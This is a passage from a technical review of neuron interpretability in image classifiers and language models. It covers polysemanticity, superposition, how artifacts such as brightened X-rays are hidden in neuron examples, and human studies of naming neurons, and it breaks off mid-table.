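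Language models provide similar evidence, though it is easy to overrate. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports an experiment on GPT-2, an older language model, using film reviews marked as positive or negative. For each class, the researchers took the 30% of neurons with the highest activations, and over 60% of these neurons were the same for both classes. Two random selections of that size would share about 30%. But positive and negative reviews have a lot in common, and a neuron that responds to talk about films would count as polysemantic here even if it responded to nothing else.

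*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* raises a related objection to how people measure polysemanticity in language models. A neuron may respond only to the word "bank" but seem to mix two concepts because it is active for both river banks and savings banks.

### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

If a neuron responds to printed letters and to orcas, different neurons in the layer below presumably activate it in the two cases. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used this idea to split polysemantic neurons in image classifiers. They took the 100 ImageNet test images that activated a neuron most, and for each image they computed how much every neuron in the layer below contributed. The contribution of lower neuron $i$ to neuron $k$ is

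$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i} ,$$

which is the lower neuron's activation times the rate at which neuron $k$'s activation changes with it. (In this type of network, that amounts to a simple form of LRP.) Each image now has a list of contributions, and a clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the 100 lists into two groups. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron" with its own example images. A new image goes to whichever group has the more similar average list.

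The method was applied to the second-to-last layers of three ResNets. In the ResNet50, it split neuron #1381 into one feature for printed letters and another for orcas, and neuron #915 into one for badgers and another for the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

To check the splits at scale, the researchers measured how alike the example images look. They cropped each image to the region that mattered to the neuron and passed the crops to CLIP, a separate model that turns images into vectors and gives similar images nearby vectors. A good split puts crops close together within each group and far apart between groups. PURE did better on this measure than an older method, which groups images by the activations in the neuron's own layer, for all three networks and for splits into two, three, four or five groups. Activations reflect everything in the picture, including a boat or aeroplane next to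 whatever the neuron responds to, while the contributions PURE uses concern only that neuron.

The CLIP measure also gives a rough idea of how common polysemantic neurons are. Splitting made a larger difference for "a few hundred" of the 2,048 neurons in the ResNet50 layer, and the researchers concluded that most neurons respond mainly to one thing. However, they judged three of five randomly picked neurons to be polysemantic. Five is a tiny sample, but the few hundred may include only the obvious cases.

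CLIP can also make the opposite mistake. Neuron #271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, although the network probably treats them as the same thing. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison still needs testing with human judges.

PURE's main weakness for finding artifacts is that it can only separate what appears in the top 100 images. For the grass neuron, all 100 show grass, so the method might just split them into two kinds of lawn. Running it on images from the suspicious class would avoid this, but someone has to suspect that class first.

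### The case for single neurons

Some neurons do match one concept well. Elhage and colleagues point to neurons that detect curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, another image classifier. The PURE study found neurons for chains, seashores and coral-like structures. The discussion so far doesn't explain why a concept should line up with a neuron when so many other directions are available.

The likely explanation is the activation function. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own directions special. In the earlier example, the two concepts had directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). If only the second concept is present, the activations are (−0.6, 0.8), which ReLU changes to (0, 0.8). Reading along the second direction now gives 0.64 instead of 1, and reading along the first gives 0.48, although that concept is absent. If each concept had its own neuron, ReLU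 would leave both unchanged. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. They stress that this makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and that superposition has the opposite effect.

Work on language models supports the incentive. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked neurons by their contribution to this choice, using a method partly based on LRP, and replaced the activations of all but the top-ranked neurons with their average values. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference for the right verb almost completely, and averaging out those neurons instead almost removed it. They needed about as many components with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network designed to find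 cleaner units than neurons.

Each block of the model applies an activation function to its neurons and then mixes the results into an output. When Arora and colleagues described the same behaviour using the components of that output, they needed about 100 times as many components as neurons. They suggest this is because no activation function acts on the output components one by one. Even when a task needs only 200 neurons, each of them may have more than one meaning. A neuron that handles plural subjects in one sentence may do something unrelated in another.

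Neurons can also make a layer look easier to interpret than it is. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses an activation function that produces more interpretable neurons, and mentions the hypothesis that it creates two tiers of concepts. Concepts in the upper tier line up with neurons and would dominate whenever they are present. Those in the lower tier would have a large effect only when no dominant concept is present. An artifact in the lower tier would be very hard to find by inspecting neurons.

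Two recent papers looked for single-concept neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. In one of them, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) used hospital emergency records, with diagnosis codes as the concepts. (A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.) They scored each neuron from 0 to 1 by how much of its total association with the codes belonged to a single code. Most neurons were not specific to any code. The highest score was 0.73, for neuron 113 in layer 12, which was associated with congenital malformations. They tested the best match for each of four prediction tasks, and two were statistically significant. They take this as evidence that interpretable neurons can emerge naturally, but say they found no grandmother cells.

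The follow-up, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), *ConceptTracer*, tested neurons more carefully, by shuffling the diagnosis codes among patients to see what scores chance produces. Less than 1% of neurons passed. The best matches now involved conditions such as depression and heart failure, and none involved congenital malformations. *ConceptTracer* also used a newer version of TabPFN and different scores, so it's unclear which change made the difference. Either way, the results are much better evidence that some fairly specific neurons exist than that a typical neuron can be named.

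### A rare artifact that predicts the class

Artifacts are often rare in the data but very informative when they appear, and the accounts above differ on where a network should store one. If activation functions reliably gave important concepts their own neurons, a strongly predictive watermark would have its own neuron, and that neuron's example images would show watermarks. The two neurons for the planted noise in the heart recordings come close to this, but that noise was not rare.

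Under superposition, the watermark should share a neuron with another concept. In the toy model with two concepts and one hidden unit, grass occurs in a share $p$ of images and the watermark occurs independently in a share $q$. When present, their strengths are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. The watermark is $I$ times as important as grass. If the network drops a concept, it minimizes the error by outputting that concept's average, and the error equals the concept's variance. If the two concepts share the unit, errors occur only when both are present. Each reading is then off by the smaller of the two strengths, which has a mean square of 1/6.

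| What the unit stores | Average error |
|---|---|
| Grass only | $I\,(q/3 - q^2/4)$ |
| Watermark only | $p/3 - p^2/4$ |
| Both | $pq\,(1 + I)/6$ |

When grass appears in 20% of images and the watermark in 1%, sharing the unit gives the lowest error for any $I$ between about 0.11 and 169. The watermark would have to be about 170 times as important as grass for the unit to represent it alone. Sharing adds little error because the watermark is rare and so seldom appears in the same image as grass.

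The range narrows if the two occur together more often. If every image with a watermark also contains grass, sharing is better only for $I$ between about 1 and 33. So superposition should pair an artifact with concepts that are usually absent when it is present, which are likely to come from other classes. This would make the neuron harder to name, because its example images would then come from classes unrelated to the artifact.

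An artifact can also be too rare for the network to represent at all. In the toy models of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent concepts tended to be better represented. A watermark that appears in only a handful of images has to be very useful in each of them for the network to learn it.

If a neuron mixes an artifact with another feature by accident, chance determines the other feature, which should change when someone retrains the network from different random weights. Superposition also allows the other feature to change, but it should still be something that rarely appears alongside the artifact. Channel 361 of the VGG-16, which responds to faint writing, whiskers and spiders' webs, could be an example of either. Or it may respond to thin pale lines, in which case it has a single meaning and nobody thought of the right name for it.

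## Why some artifacts do not show in a neuron's example images

Some neurons are hard to name even when they clearly matter for an artifact, because the artifact isn't visible in their example images. The brightened chest X-rays are the best example. In the VGG16, PCX, the prototype method, found a prototype that appeared to focus on the brightened images, with high relevance for neurons #89 and #143 in the twelfth convolutional layer. But the two neurons' example images did not reveal the brightening, even to Pahde and colleagues, who had added it. In the vision transformer, PCX identified neurons #371, #279 and #99. The map of neurons didn't help there either, because it had no outlying group that focused on brightness.

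### The layer separates bright from normal images

The brightening was easy to detect from a whole layer's activations. Pahde and colleagues scored each X-ray using a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction computed from images labeled as containing or lacking a concept. They also scored each X-ray using the best single neuron in each layer, which they chose on separate images.

They used the AUROC to measure how well the scores separated the two kinds of image. This is the chance that a randomly chosen brightened image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Average precision is stricter when an artifact is rare, because it falls quickly if normal images rank near the top.

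| Network and layer | CAV: AUROC | CAV: average precision | Best neuron: AUROC | Best neuron: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| VGG16, layer 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| ResNet50, block 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
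| ResNet50, block 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| ResNet50, block 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Vision transformer, last layer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The information is therefore present in every layer tested, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. In the early layers of the VGG16, it is spread over many neurons, and no single neuron detects the artifact well. But in the third block of the ResNet50, one neuron ranks brightened X-rays above the other images almost perfectly. Its most activating images must be nearly all brightened X-rays, so they would contain the artifact, but a person would have difficulty noticing it.

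The evidence that the network uses brightness is that its accuracy fell when the researchers brightened every test image. A perfect AUROC doesn't show this, since a layer can contain information that later layers ignore. We also don't know how well #89 and #143 would do on their own, because the comparison skipped the twelfth layer.

### A change with no location

Cropping example images to the region that the neuron's heatmap highlights works well for a ruler, because it removes almost everything else.

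Brightening affects the whole X-ray. If all 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image contributed about equally, each would receive about 0.002% of the relevance. The crop would then show whichever spot happened to receive slightly more. The neuron might also respond to brightness combined with some structure, such as the edge of a rib. A person who looked at a dozen cropped ribs would probably name the neuron "rib".

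Explanations based on example images can work well when the artifact has a location. Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a thick black border around the image and another not to rely on it, then asked people whether the border had influenced each prediction. With CRP heatmaps and example images chosen by relevance, participants correctly identified 89% of the cases in which the border had influenced the prediction and 73% of those in which it had not. With the next best method, an ordinary heatmap called Grad-CAM, they identified 75% and 53%. But the participants knew which artifact to look for, and a heatmap can highlight a border.

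People do much worse without those advantages. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on chosen artifacts and tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps and similar methods, concept activation, and rankings of training images. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the artifact in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The study did not test neurons' example images, but a blurred background poses much the same problem as a change of brightness.

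### Nothing to compare with

A viewer can notice that an X-ray is too bright only if they know how bright it should be. A ruler on skin is easier to notice because viewers don't expect to see one there.

Suppose normal X-rays have an average grey value between 90 and 150, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and brightening adds 40. The brightened images then average between 130 and 190, so many of them are no brighter than some normal ones. A network could still separate the two groups if, for example, the space around the body is black in every normal image and grey in every brightened one. A viewer who sees only brightened images has no black background for comparison and may assume the grey comes from the scanner.

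Pahde and colleagues grouped the X-rays with SpRAy and highlighted a cluster of normal images to compare with the brightened cluster. A neuron's example images usually come without a comparison group.

### The border of the black circle

Sometimes the network uses only part of what a person would call the artifact. In the skin images, Pahde and colleagues knew which pixels belonged to the black circle they had added. They computed heatmaps for the circle's CAV and turned each into a mask of highlighted pixels. They then compared this mask with the true one using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two masks share divided by the total area they cover together.

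The IoU reached 0.68 in the best layer for the timestamps in the digestive tract images, but it never exceeded 0.16 for the black circle in any of the eight layers tested in the VGG16 and the ResNet50. For both networks, the heatmaps highlighted only the border of the circle.

A heatmap can therefore have a low IoU even when it is in the right place. If the true mask covers 10,000 pixels and the network uses a band of 1,000 pixels inside it, the IoU is 0.1, although every highlighted pixel belongs to the artifact. In the experiment, between 32% and 55% of the relevance fell inside the true mask. Networks that responded to the contrast at the artifact's border would produce a similar result, since half of an edge lies on the skin side.

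A crop around that border would show a curved dark edge, but moles have those too. Someone who wasn't expecting the microscope's border could easily name the neuron after something else. Still, Pahde and colleagues did recognise the black border in the example images of a large group of neurons, although they had added it themselves.

### High activations that do not mean more

Choosing the most activating images makes sense if a high activation means that the concept is strongly present. This assumption can fail in the last layer of the vision transformers, where no ReLU sets negative values to zero.

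A hypothetical neuron might have an activation of about 2 on normal X-rays and −3 on brightened ones. It would separate the two groups perfectly, but its most activating images would all be normal. Its AUROC for brightness would be 0, so a search for the neuron with the highest AUROC would also miss it. A CAV avoids this problem by giving the neuron a negative weight.

Choosing examples by relevance can help. If the neuron has a weight of −1 to "cardiomegaly", it contributes −2 to the score on normal images and 3 on brightened ones, so the brightened images are the most relevant for that class. Pahde and colleagues chose the examples for #371, #279 and #99 by relevance, so the sign alone cannot explain why neurons in this layer are hard to interpret.

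### Neurons that respond to an absence

A neuron can also be active because something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. In symbols, if $x$ is the rest of the input and $C$ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is not, the condition for neuron $j$ is

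$$f_j([x, C=1]) < f_j([x, C=0]) .$$

A network can build such a neuron with a negative weight from a lower neuron that detects the concept. The neuron also needs something to activate it when the concept is missing, such as another concept or a constant. An invented example is

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 \times \text{mole} - 4 \times \text{band-aid}) .$$

The neuron's activation is 3 for a mole on its own and 0 for a mole next to a band-aid. Its example images show moles, and nothing in them suggests that band-aids matter. The images with the lowest activations don't help either, because a band-aid and bare skin both give 0. Before the ReLU, however, the band-aid gives −4 and bare skin gives 0, so Hesse and colleagues look for the images that give the lowest value before the activation function.

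Relevance can also miss a neuron that an artifact switches off. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on normal X-rays and a weight of −2 to "cardiomegaly", so it lowers the score by 6. If brightening the image reduces the activation to 0, the score rises by 6, but LRP gives the neuron a relevance of 0 because it contributes nothing on the brightened image. PCX could not find it by looking for high relevance in the brightened images. Neurons #89 and #143 did have high relevance there, so brightening can't simply have switched them off.

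A heatmap can only highlight what is in the picture, and a concept that counts against a class rarely appears in that class's own images. Hesse and colleagues therefore suggest computing a class's heatmaps on images of other classes, where such a concept shows up with negative relevance.

They first tried both ideas on networks small enough to check by hand. One network learned to decide whether an image of scattered red and blue pixels also contained a green one. For the answer "no green pixel", an ordinary heatmap and the most activating patches showed only red and blue pixels. The green pixel appeared in the least activating patch and in the negative part of a heatmap computed on an image that contained one.

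They then tested three ImageNet models. For every neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. In a VGG19, a larger relative of the VGG16, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with one of the patches that activated the neuron least. In a ResNet50, the corresponding values were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer.

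The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of the VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in the ResNet50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. Most of these neurons therefore have something that suppresses them, but suppression may not be a large part of what each neuron does, since the researchers deliberately picked the patches with the lowest activations. Several concepts can also suppress the same neuron. The full sets of eight patches contained more than one concept, and the researchers selected three similar patches by hand for the published examples.

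The least activating patches also change the ResNet50's answers much less often when they can only suppress neurons. Pasting in eight of these patches for an image's most important channel changed the answer in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch of another animal is also evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

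In their last experiment, they trained networks on skin images with an artifact: every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it, and no malignant one did. They tried to correct the networks during training by penalising any relevance that fell on the patch. One version applied the penalty only to the heatmap for "benign", and the other also applied it to the heatmap for "malignant" on the same images. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

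| Training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for "benign" | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty for both answers | 89% | 81% | 59% |

With the penalty for "benign" alone, the network recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch. It relied less on the patch as evidence for "benign", but the patch still lowered the score for "malignant". Penalising both classes raised the figure to 43%, but a network that misses more than half of these lesions must still be using the patch to some extent. Hesse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that penalising both removes the bias, because the accuracy without patches matches that of a network trained on unbiased data.

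The output neuron for "malignant" in the uncorrected network would be very hard to understand from example images, because they would show malignant lesions without patches, which is what a viewer would expect from a network that worked properly.

### Displays that show a contrast

The simplest addition is to show the least activating images next to the most activating ones. For a brightness neuron, this might put dark X-rays beside bright ones. Hesse and colleagues checked that their least activating patches suppress neurons, but did not test whether people could name a neuron more accurately after seeing them.

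Borowski (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked participants which of two new images would strongly activate a channel. They were right 92% of the time after seeing natural example images and 82% after seeing synthetic ones. However, someone can pick the right image because it looks similar overall to the examples, without knowing what the channel responds to.

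The most and least activating X-rays come from different patients, so they differ in much more than brightness. A pair of images that differ only in the artifact would show it more clearly. For #89, the pair could be the same X-ray before and after brightening, with the neuron's activation under each.

Some evidence from neuroscience suggests that such pairs matter. In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) looked for brain regions that represent particular concepts. They tested each candidate with images edited to remove the concept and keep the rest of the picture. Without this check, a large fraction of the regions they found would have been false positives.

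Making a pair by hand requires a guess about the artifact. *DiG-IN* (2023) describes a program that avoids this by editing an image to make a chosen neuron's activation as high or as low as possible. The researchers applied it to neurons that earlier work had linked to spurious features. The edits could reveal an artifact that nobody had thought of, but the method keeps the main object fixed and changes mostly the background. It therefore suits a watermark but would not suit a brightness neuron, because the program would have to brighten the heart as well.

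Image pairs that show global changes already exist for a different purpose. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) shows edited versions of images with altered brightness, contrast or saturation to explain why a model is unreliable on them. Doing the same for a neuron would require letting the program edit the whole image and finding a way to stop it from changing everything else along with the brightness.

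## What people conclude from a neuron's example images

Example images are useful only if people draw the right conclusions from them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 377 people, who gave about 13,400 answers about six vision transformers. The study used sparse autoencoder features, which should be easier to understand than neurons.

Participants studied nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps showing where the feature responded in each, and a synthetic image generated to activate it. In one experiment, they then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

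A click's score depends on $p$, the share of pixels with a lower heatmap value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$, the share with a value below the average:

$$s = 0.5\,\frac{p}{p_\mu} \ \text{ if } p < p_\mu, \qquad s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

If 80% of a heatmap's pixels are below its average value, a click on a pixel that has a higher value than 90% of the others scores 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks on this heatmap would average only 0.35. The same score is therefore more impressive for a feature that responds in a small spot than for one that responds across half the image.

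The median click score ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 across the six models, so people could usually find the right region. Their descriptions were less convincing. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted crops from the nine photographs. Descriptions of unrelated features averaged 0.19, and the best descriptions scored about 0.35. The medians for the six models were between 0.25 and 0.27, roughly halfway between those two scores.

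People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were most confident about features from a model called DINOv2, with an average of 3.68 out of 5. But DINOv2 came last for clicks and for how well different people's descriptions agreed, and second to last for how well the descriptions fitted the images.

Models whose features responded in small, confined regions scored higher on all three measures, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. This result matters especially for artifacts such as a change of brightness. But the comparison covered only six models, and an earlier study of single neurons found no reliable link between how localized a neuron's response is and how well people understand it.

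### Choosing between two images

That earlier study, like most work on this question, used Borowski's easier task, in which people pick which of two new images activates a neuron more. They usually see both the neuron's most and least activating images, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Borowski ran this task with 10 people in one experiment and 23 in another. The 92% accuracy with natural images was for people who saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating examples. Accuracy was 73% when they saw one strongly activating example and no weakly activating ones. Experts on neural networks did no better than other participants. The hardest channels had example images with little in common, or with several possible themes. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not explain how they had done it.

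Colin and colleagues tested whether people can succeed by elimination. If the least activating images all show corn and one of the new images shows corn, the other one must be correct. They repeated the task for two models but replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. Accuracy was 60.0% for a ResNet-50, with 62 participants, and 53.6% for a vision transformer, with 46, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

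Compared with what people achieved with uninformative examples, accuracy was 27 points higher for the transformer and 23 points higher for the ResNet-50. The original accuracies alone make the ResNet-50 look easier to understand, at 83% compared with 80% for the transformer.

### Larger models and less extreme images

The original accuracies came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which tested whether people find the neurons of larger and newer models easier to understand. This is plausible because a larger model has more room to give each concept its own neuron. The study had more than 1,900 participants and covered 767 neurons from nine models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

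Accuracy with natural images was about 80% for all nine models. None was easier to understand than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old.

A small change to the task produced a more worrying result for artifact analysis. In the original task, the new images came from the extreme ends of each neuron's ranking. When the researchers took the more activating image from the 99th percentile instead, accuracy dropped sharply, and it dropped further at the 95th. With synthetic examples, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. Neurons that people understood well in the original task were not necessarily easy to understand in the harder versions.

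The invented grass neuron shows how an artifact could be involved. Its watermark images rank between 401st and 500th out of 10,000, around the 95th percentile. Someone who has named the neuron "grass" will always choose correctly in the easy version, since the strongly activating image always shows grass. But the name doesn't help them choose between a watermarked image and one that doesn't activate the neuron if neither contains grass.

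Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder versions are fair because each neuron's activations taper off smoothly. They would expect a second kind of behaviour at lower activations to produce a separate peak. That is reasonable for a common concept, but I expect that a rare watermark that varies in strength would produce no visible peak.

### Finding the part that matters

Someone looking for an artifact needs to know which part of an image activates the neuron. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested more directly whether people can tell. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy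 that activated the neuron more. Both copies show the same scene, so overall similarity to the examples is much less helpful.

The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed data from 50 in each of five groups. Workers who saw no examples were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter most. Those who saw examples were right between 66% and 68% of the time, with little difference between natural, synthetic and mixed examples.

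One group saw natural examples with everything blurred except the most important patch, which is similar to cropping example images to the region a heatmap highlights. The blurring gave no clear advantage. The participants who judged black borders with CRP did far better, but they knew which artifact to look for.

### Asking people whether a feature is spurious

In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi had workers judge directly whether a neuron's feature was part of the object or merely appeared alongside it. They call these core and spurious features. For the class "band aid", for example, fingers are a spurious feature. The workers based each judgment on five images that strongly activated the neuron, which came from the second-to-last layer of a classifier trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. Singla and Feizi then used the neurons' activation maps to mark core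 and spurious features in many more images, and found that the workers' judgments generalized well to these images.

Fingers are easy to judge in this way because they are visible and clearly separate from the band-aid. The method has more trouble with an artifact that lies on the object. If a neuron responds to brightness and its activation map highlights the heart, a worker would see a highlighted heart and call the feature core. A judgment of "core" therefore shows that the neuron responds in the right place, but it may still be responding to an artifact there.

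### Clear images that mislead

Images can also suggest a clear but wrong answer. In work cited by Zimmermann and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues (2023) built circuits into networks so that synthetic visualizations showed arbitrary patterns, unrelated to how the networks process photographs.

An invented neuron shows how this can work. Let $f$ be a response to watermarks and $g$ a response to flowers, both between 0 and 10. Let $s$ be 1 for synthetic images and 0 for photographs, which a network can often tell apart because synthetic images look so unusual. The neuron's activation is

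$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(f - 100s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(g - 100(1 - s)) .$$

The neuron responds only to watermarks in a photograph, where the second term is zero, and only to flowers in a synthetic image, where the first term is zero. A program that adjusts a synthetic image to activate the neuron will therefore draw flowers, even though flowers in photographs never activate it. Real photographs that activate the neuron would reveal the difference, because they would show watermarks.

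But real examples can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, a language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often seemed to share one simple concept, but sentences from a different dataset could suggest another. The researchers say this happens partly because any one dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, and recommend testing a hypothesis on several datasets.

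The same could happen with images. Suppose a neuron responds to thin pale lines. Its examples might be white hairs in a skin dataset, whiskers in animal photographs, and pacemaker wires in chest X-rays. A hospital that looks only at its own X-rays would probably name the neuron "pacemaker wire". The name would fit those examples, but the neuron would also respond to any other thin pale line, such as a catheter.

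### Scoring example images automatically

Human experiments are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes measures that a computer can calculate. SemanticLens, which can also name neurons, uses a separate vision model, such as CLIP or DINOv2, to turn each example image into a vector. Similar images get vectors that point in similar directions.

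Clarity is the average similarity between a neuron's example images. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are their vectors and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, it is

$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ne i} \cos(v_i, v_j) .$$

To measure polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm splits the examples into two groups. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the vectors in each group, the measure is

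$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos(s_1, s_2) .$$

Redundancy applies to a set of neurons. Let $\vartheta_k$ be the average vector of neuron $k$'s examples. For each of the $m$ neurons, the calculation finds the most similar other neuron, and then averages these similarities:

$$I_{\text{red}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k} \max_{j \ne k} \cos(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j) .$$

Suppose a neuron has four example images, two of printed letters with the vector (1, 0) and two of orcas with the vector (0, 1). Two of the six pairs match, so clarity is 1/3. The two groups have nothing in common, so polysemanticity is 1. If all four images showed letters, clarity would be 1 and polysemanticity 0. In a layer with two neurons for letters and one for orcas, redundancy would be (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67.

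These measures describe the pictures and not the neuron's function. Dreyer and colleagues note that stripes on a zebra and on a striped fish look alike but may have very different roles in a model that distinguishes the two animals. The obvious name can also be wrong when clarity is high, because a brightness neuron whose crops all show ribs would score highly.

### Do people agree with the scores?

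Dreyer and colleagues compared the measures with human judgments in three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They kept 218 of the 306 sets of answers, after excluding participants who did badly on questions with a known answer.

| Measure | What participants did | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between neurons (the basis of redundancy) | Picked the odd one out of three groups of images, two of which came from the same neuron | 59 of 108 |
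| Clarity | Chose the clearer of two groups of images, and rated how clear a single group was | 74 of 90 |
| Polysemanticity | Said whether a group of images had one theme, two, three or more, or none | 85 of 108 |

The correlations between the computed scores and people's judgments were above 0.74. In the odd-one-out task, participants answered correctly 85.6% of the time, whereas using the computed similarities to pick the answer gave over 97% accuracy. The researchers caution that crowd workers often hurry, so careful people might do better.

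The filtering may have made the agreement look stronger than it was, at least for similarity. The researchers excluded people who often picked the wrong group. They also excluded people who were more confident when they thought the images were more similar, because the researchers expected the opposite. This second exclusion removed some of the answers that would have counted against the measure.

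The studies show that a computer can predict which groups of images people will find clear or mixed. They don't test whether people understand the neuron, because nobody had to predict its activation on a new image.

### Naming a neuron after a valid object

An artifact is easy to miss when it usually appears together with something relevant. Dreyer and colleagues analysed how a ResNet50 recognises oxen and found an important neuron, #179, labelled "long fur", which is a plausible feature for identifying an ox. They traced the neuron's relevance to the layer below and found that much of it came from neurons associated with grass. They concluded that #179 responds to long-furred animals on green grass, so the label "long fur" had left out a background feature.

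Achtibat and colleagues used the same kind of tracing on a channel that was relevant for recognising the bee-eater, a bird. It drew on lower channels for horizontal pieces of wood and channels for colourful feathers, and they named it "animal on branch". Someone who looked only at the birds in its example images could have called it "colourful bird" and missed the branch.

More examples of the same kind don't help an analyst name a neuron. If every example shows both a heart and a pacemaker, the names "heart" and "pacemaker" fit equally well. The analyst needs images that distinguish between them, such as X-rays of normal hearts with pacemakers and enlarged hearts without them. If such images don't exist, the analyst can instead cover each part in turn, as in the occlusion experiment, although the covering square may itself affect the neuron.

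### Treating a number as a concept

The opposite mistake is to write "concept #179" and reason as if the neuron and the concept were the same thing. Dreyer and colleagues describe #179 in two ways. One passage calls it the long-fur neuron, and another places it in layer 3 and describes it as an unlabeled neuron whose examples show Indian people. It may respond to both, or one of the numbers may be a copying error. A reader cannot tell which from the number alone, and one who remembers only "concept #179" would not notice the conflict.

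The confusion matters when someone tries to remove an artifact from a network. Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG16 to recognise melanoma and identified 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer as responding to artifacts such as red skin, rulers and band-aids. After they removed all 40, accuracy on normal melanoma images rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when they gave the test images a reddish tint, accuracy on the other lesions still fell by over 20%.

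Removing the neurons labelled "red skin" didn't solve the problem, so some of the information about redness evidently reached the output through neurons that the researchers had not labelled as spurious. Retraining the network on images with artifacts pasted in at random worked much better, and it didn't require a complete list of the neurons involved.

### Ignoring neurons without a label

People usually start a list of names with what they expect a network to use. An artifact that nobody expected won't be on the list, so the neuron that responds to it may go unlabeled. People can then be tempted to report only the neurons with sensible names.

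In the ox analysis, three neurons in layer 3 were relevant for recognising oxen but matched none of the names on the researchers' list. The researchers looked at these neurons' example images and found Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three appear alongside oxen in the training data, partly because many of the photographs show farmers ploughing fields.

Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures with no ox in them. When a picture contained just a person, a palm tree or a cart, the network's score for "ox" was almost always lower than for real ox photographs, with an AUROC above 0.98. When it showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time.

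Some unlabelled neurons respond to things other than artifacts. In a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, many of the neurons that matched nothing on the list were polysemantic or responded to something abstract, such as a silvery texture.

In an invented example, a network classifies an X-ray as cardiomegaly with a score of 10, and an explanation of this result covers the last layer before the output.

| Neuron | Label | Relevance |
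|---|---|---|
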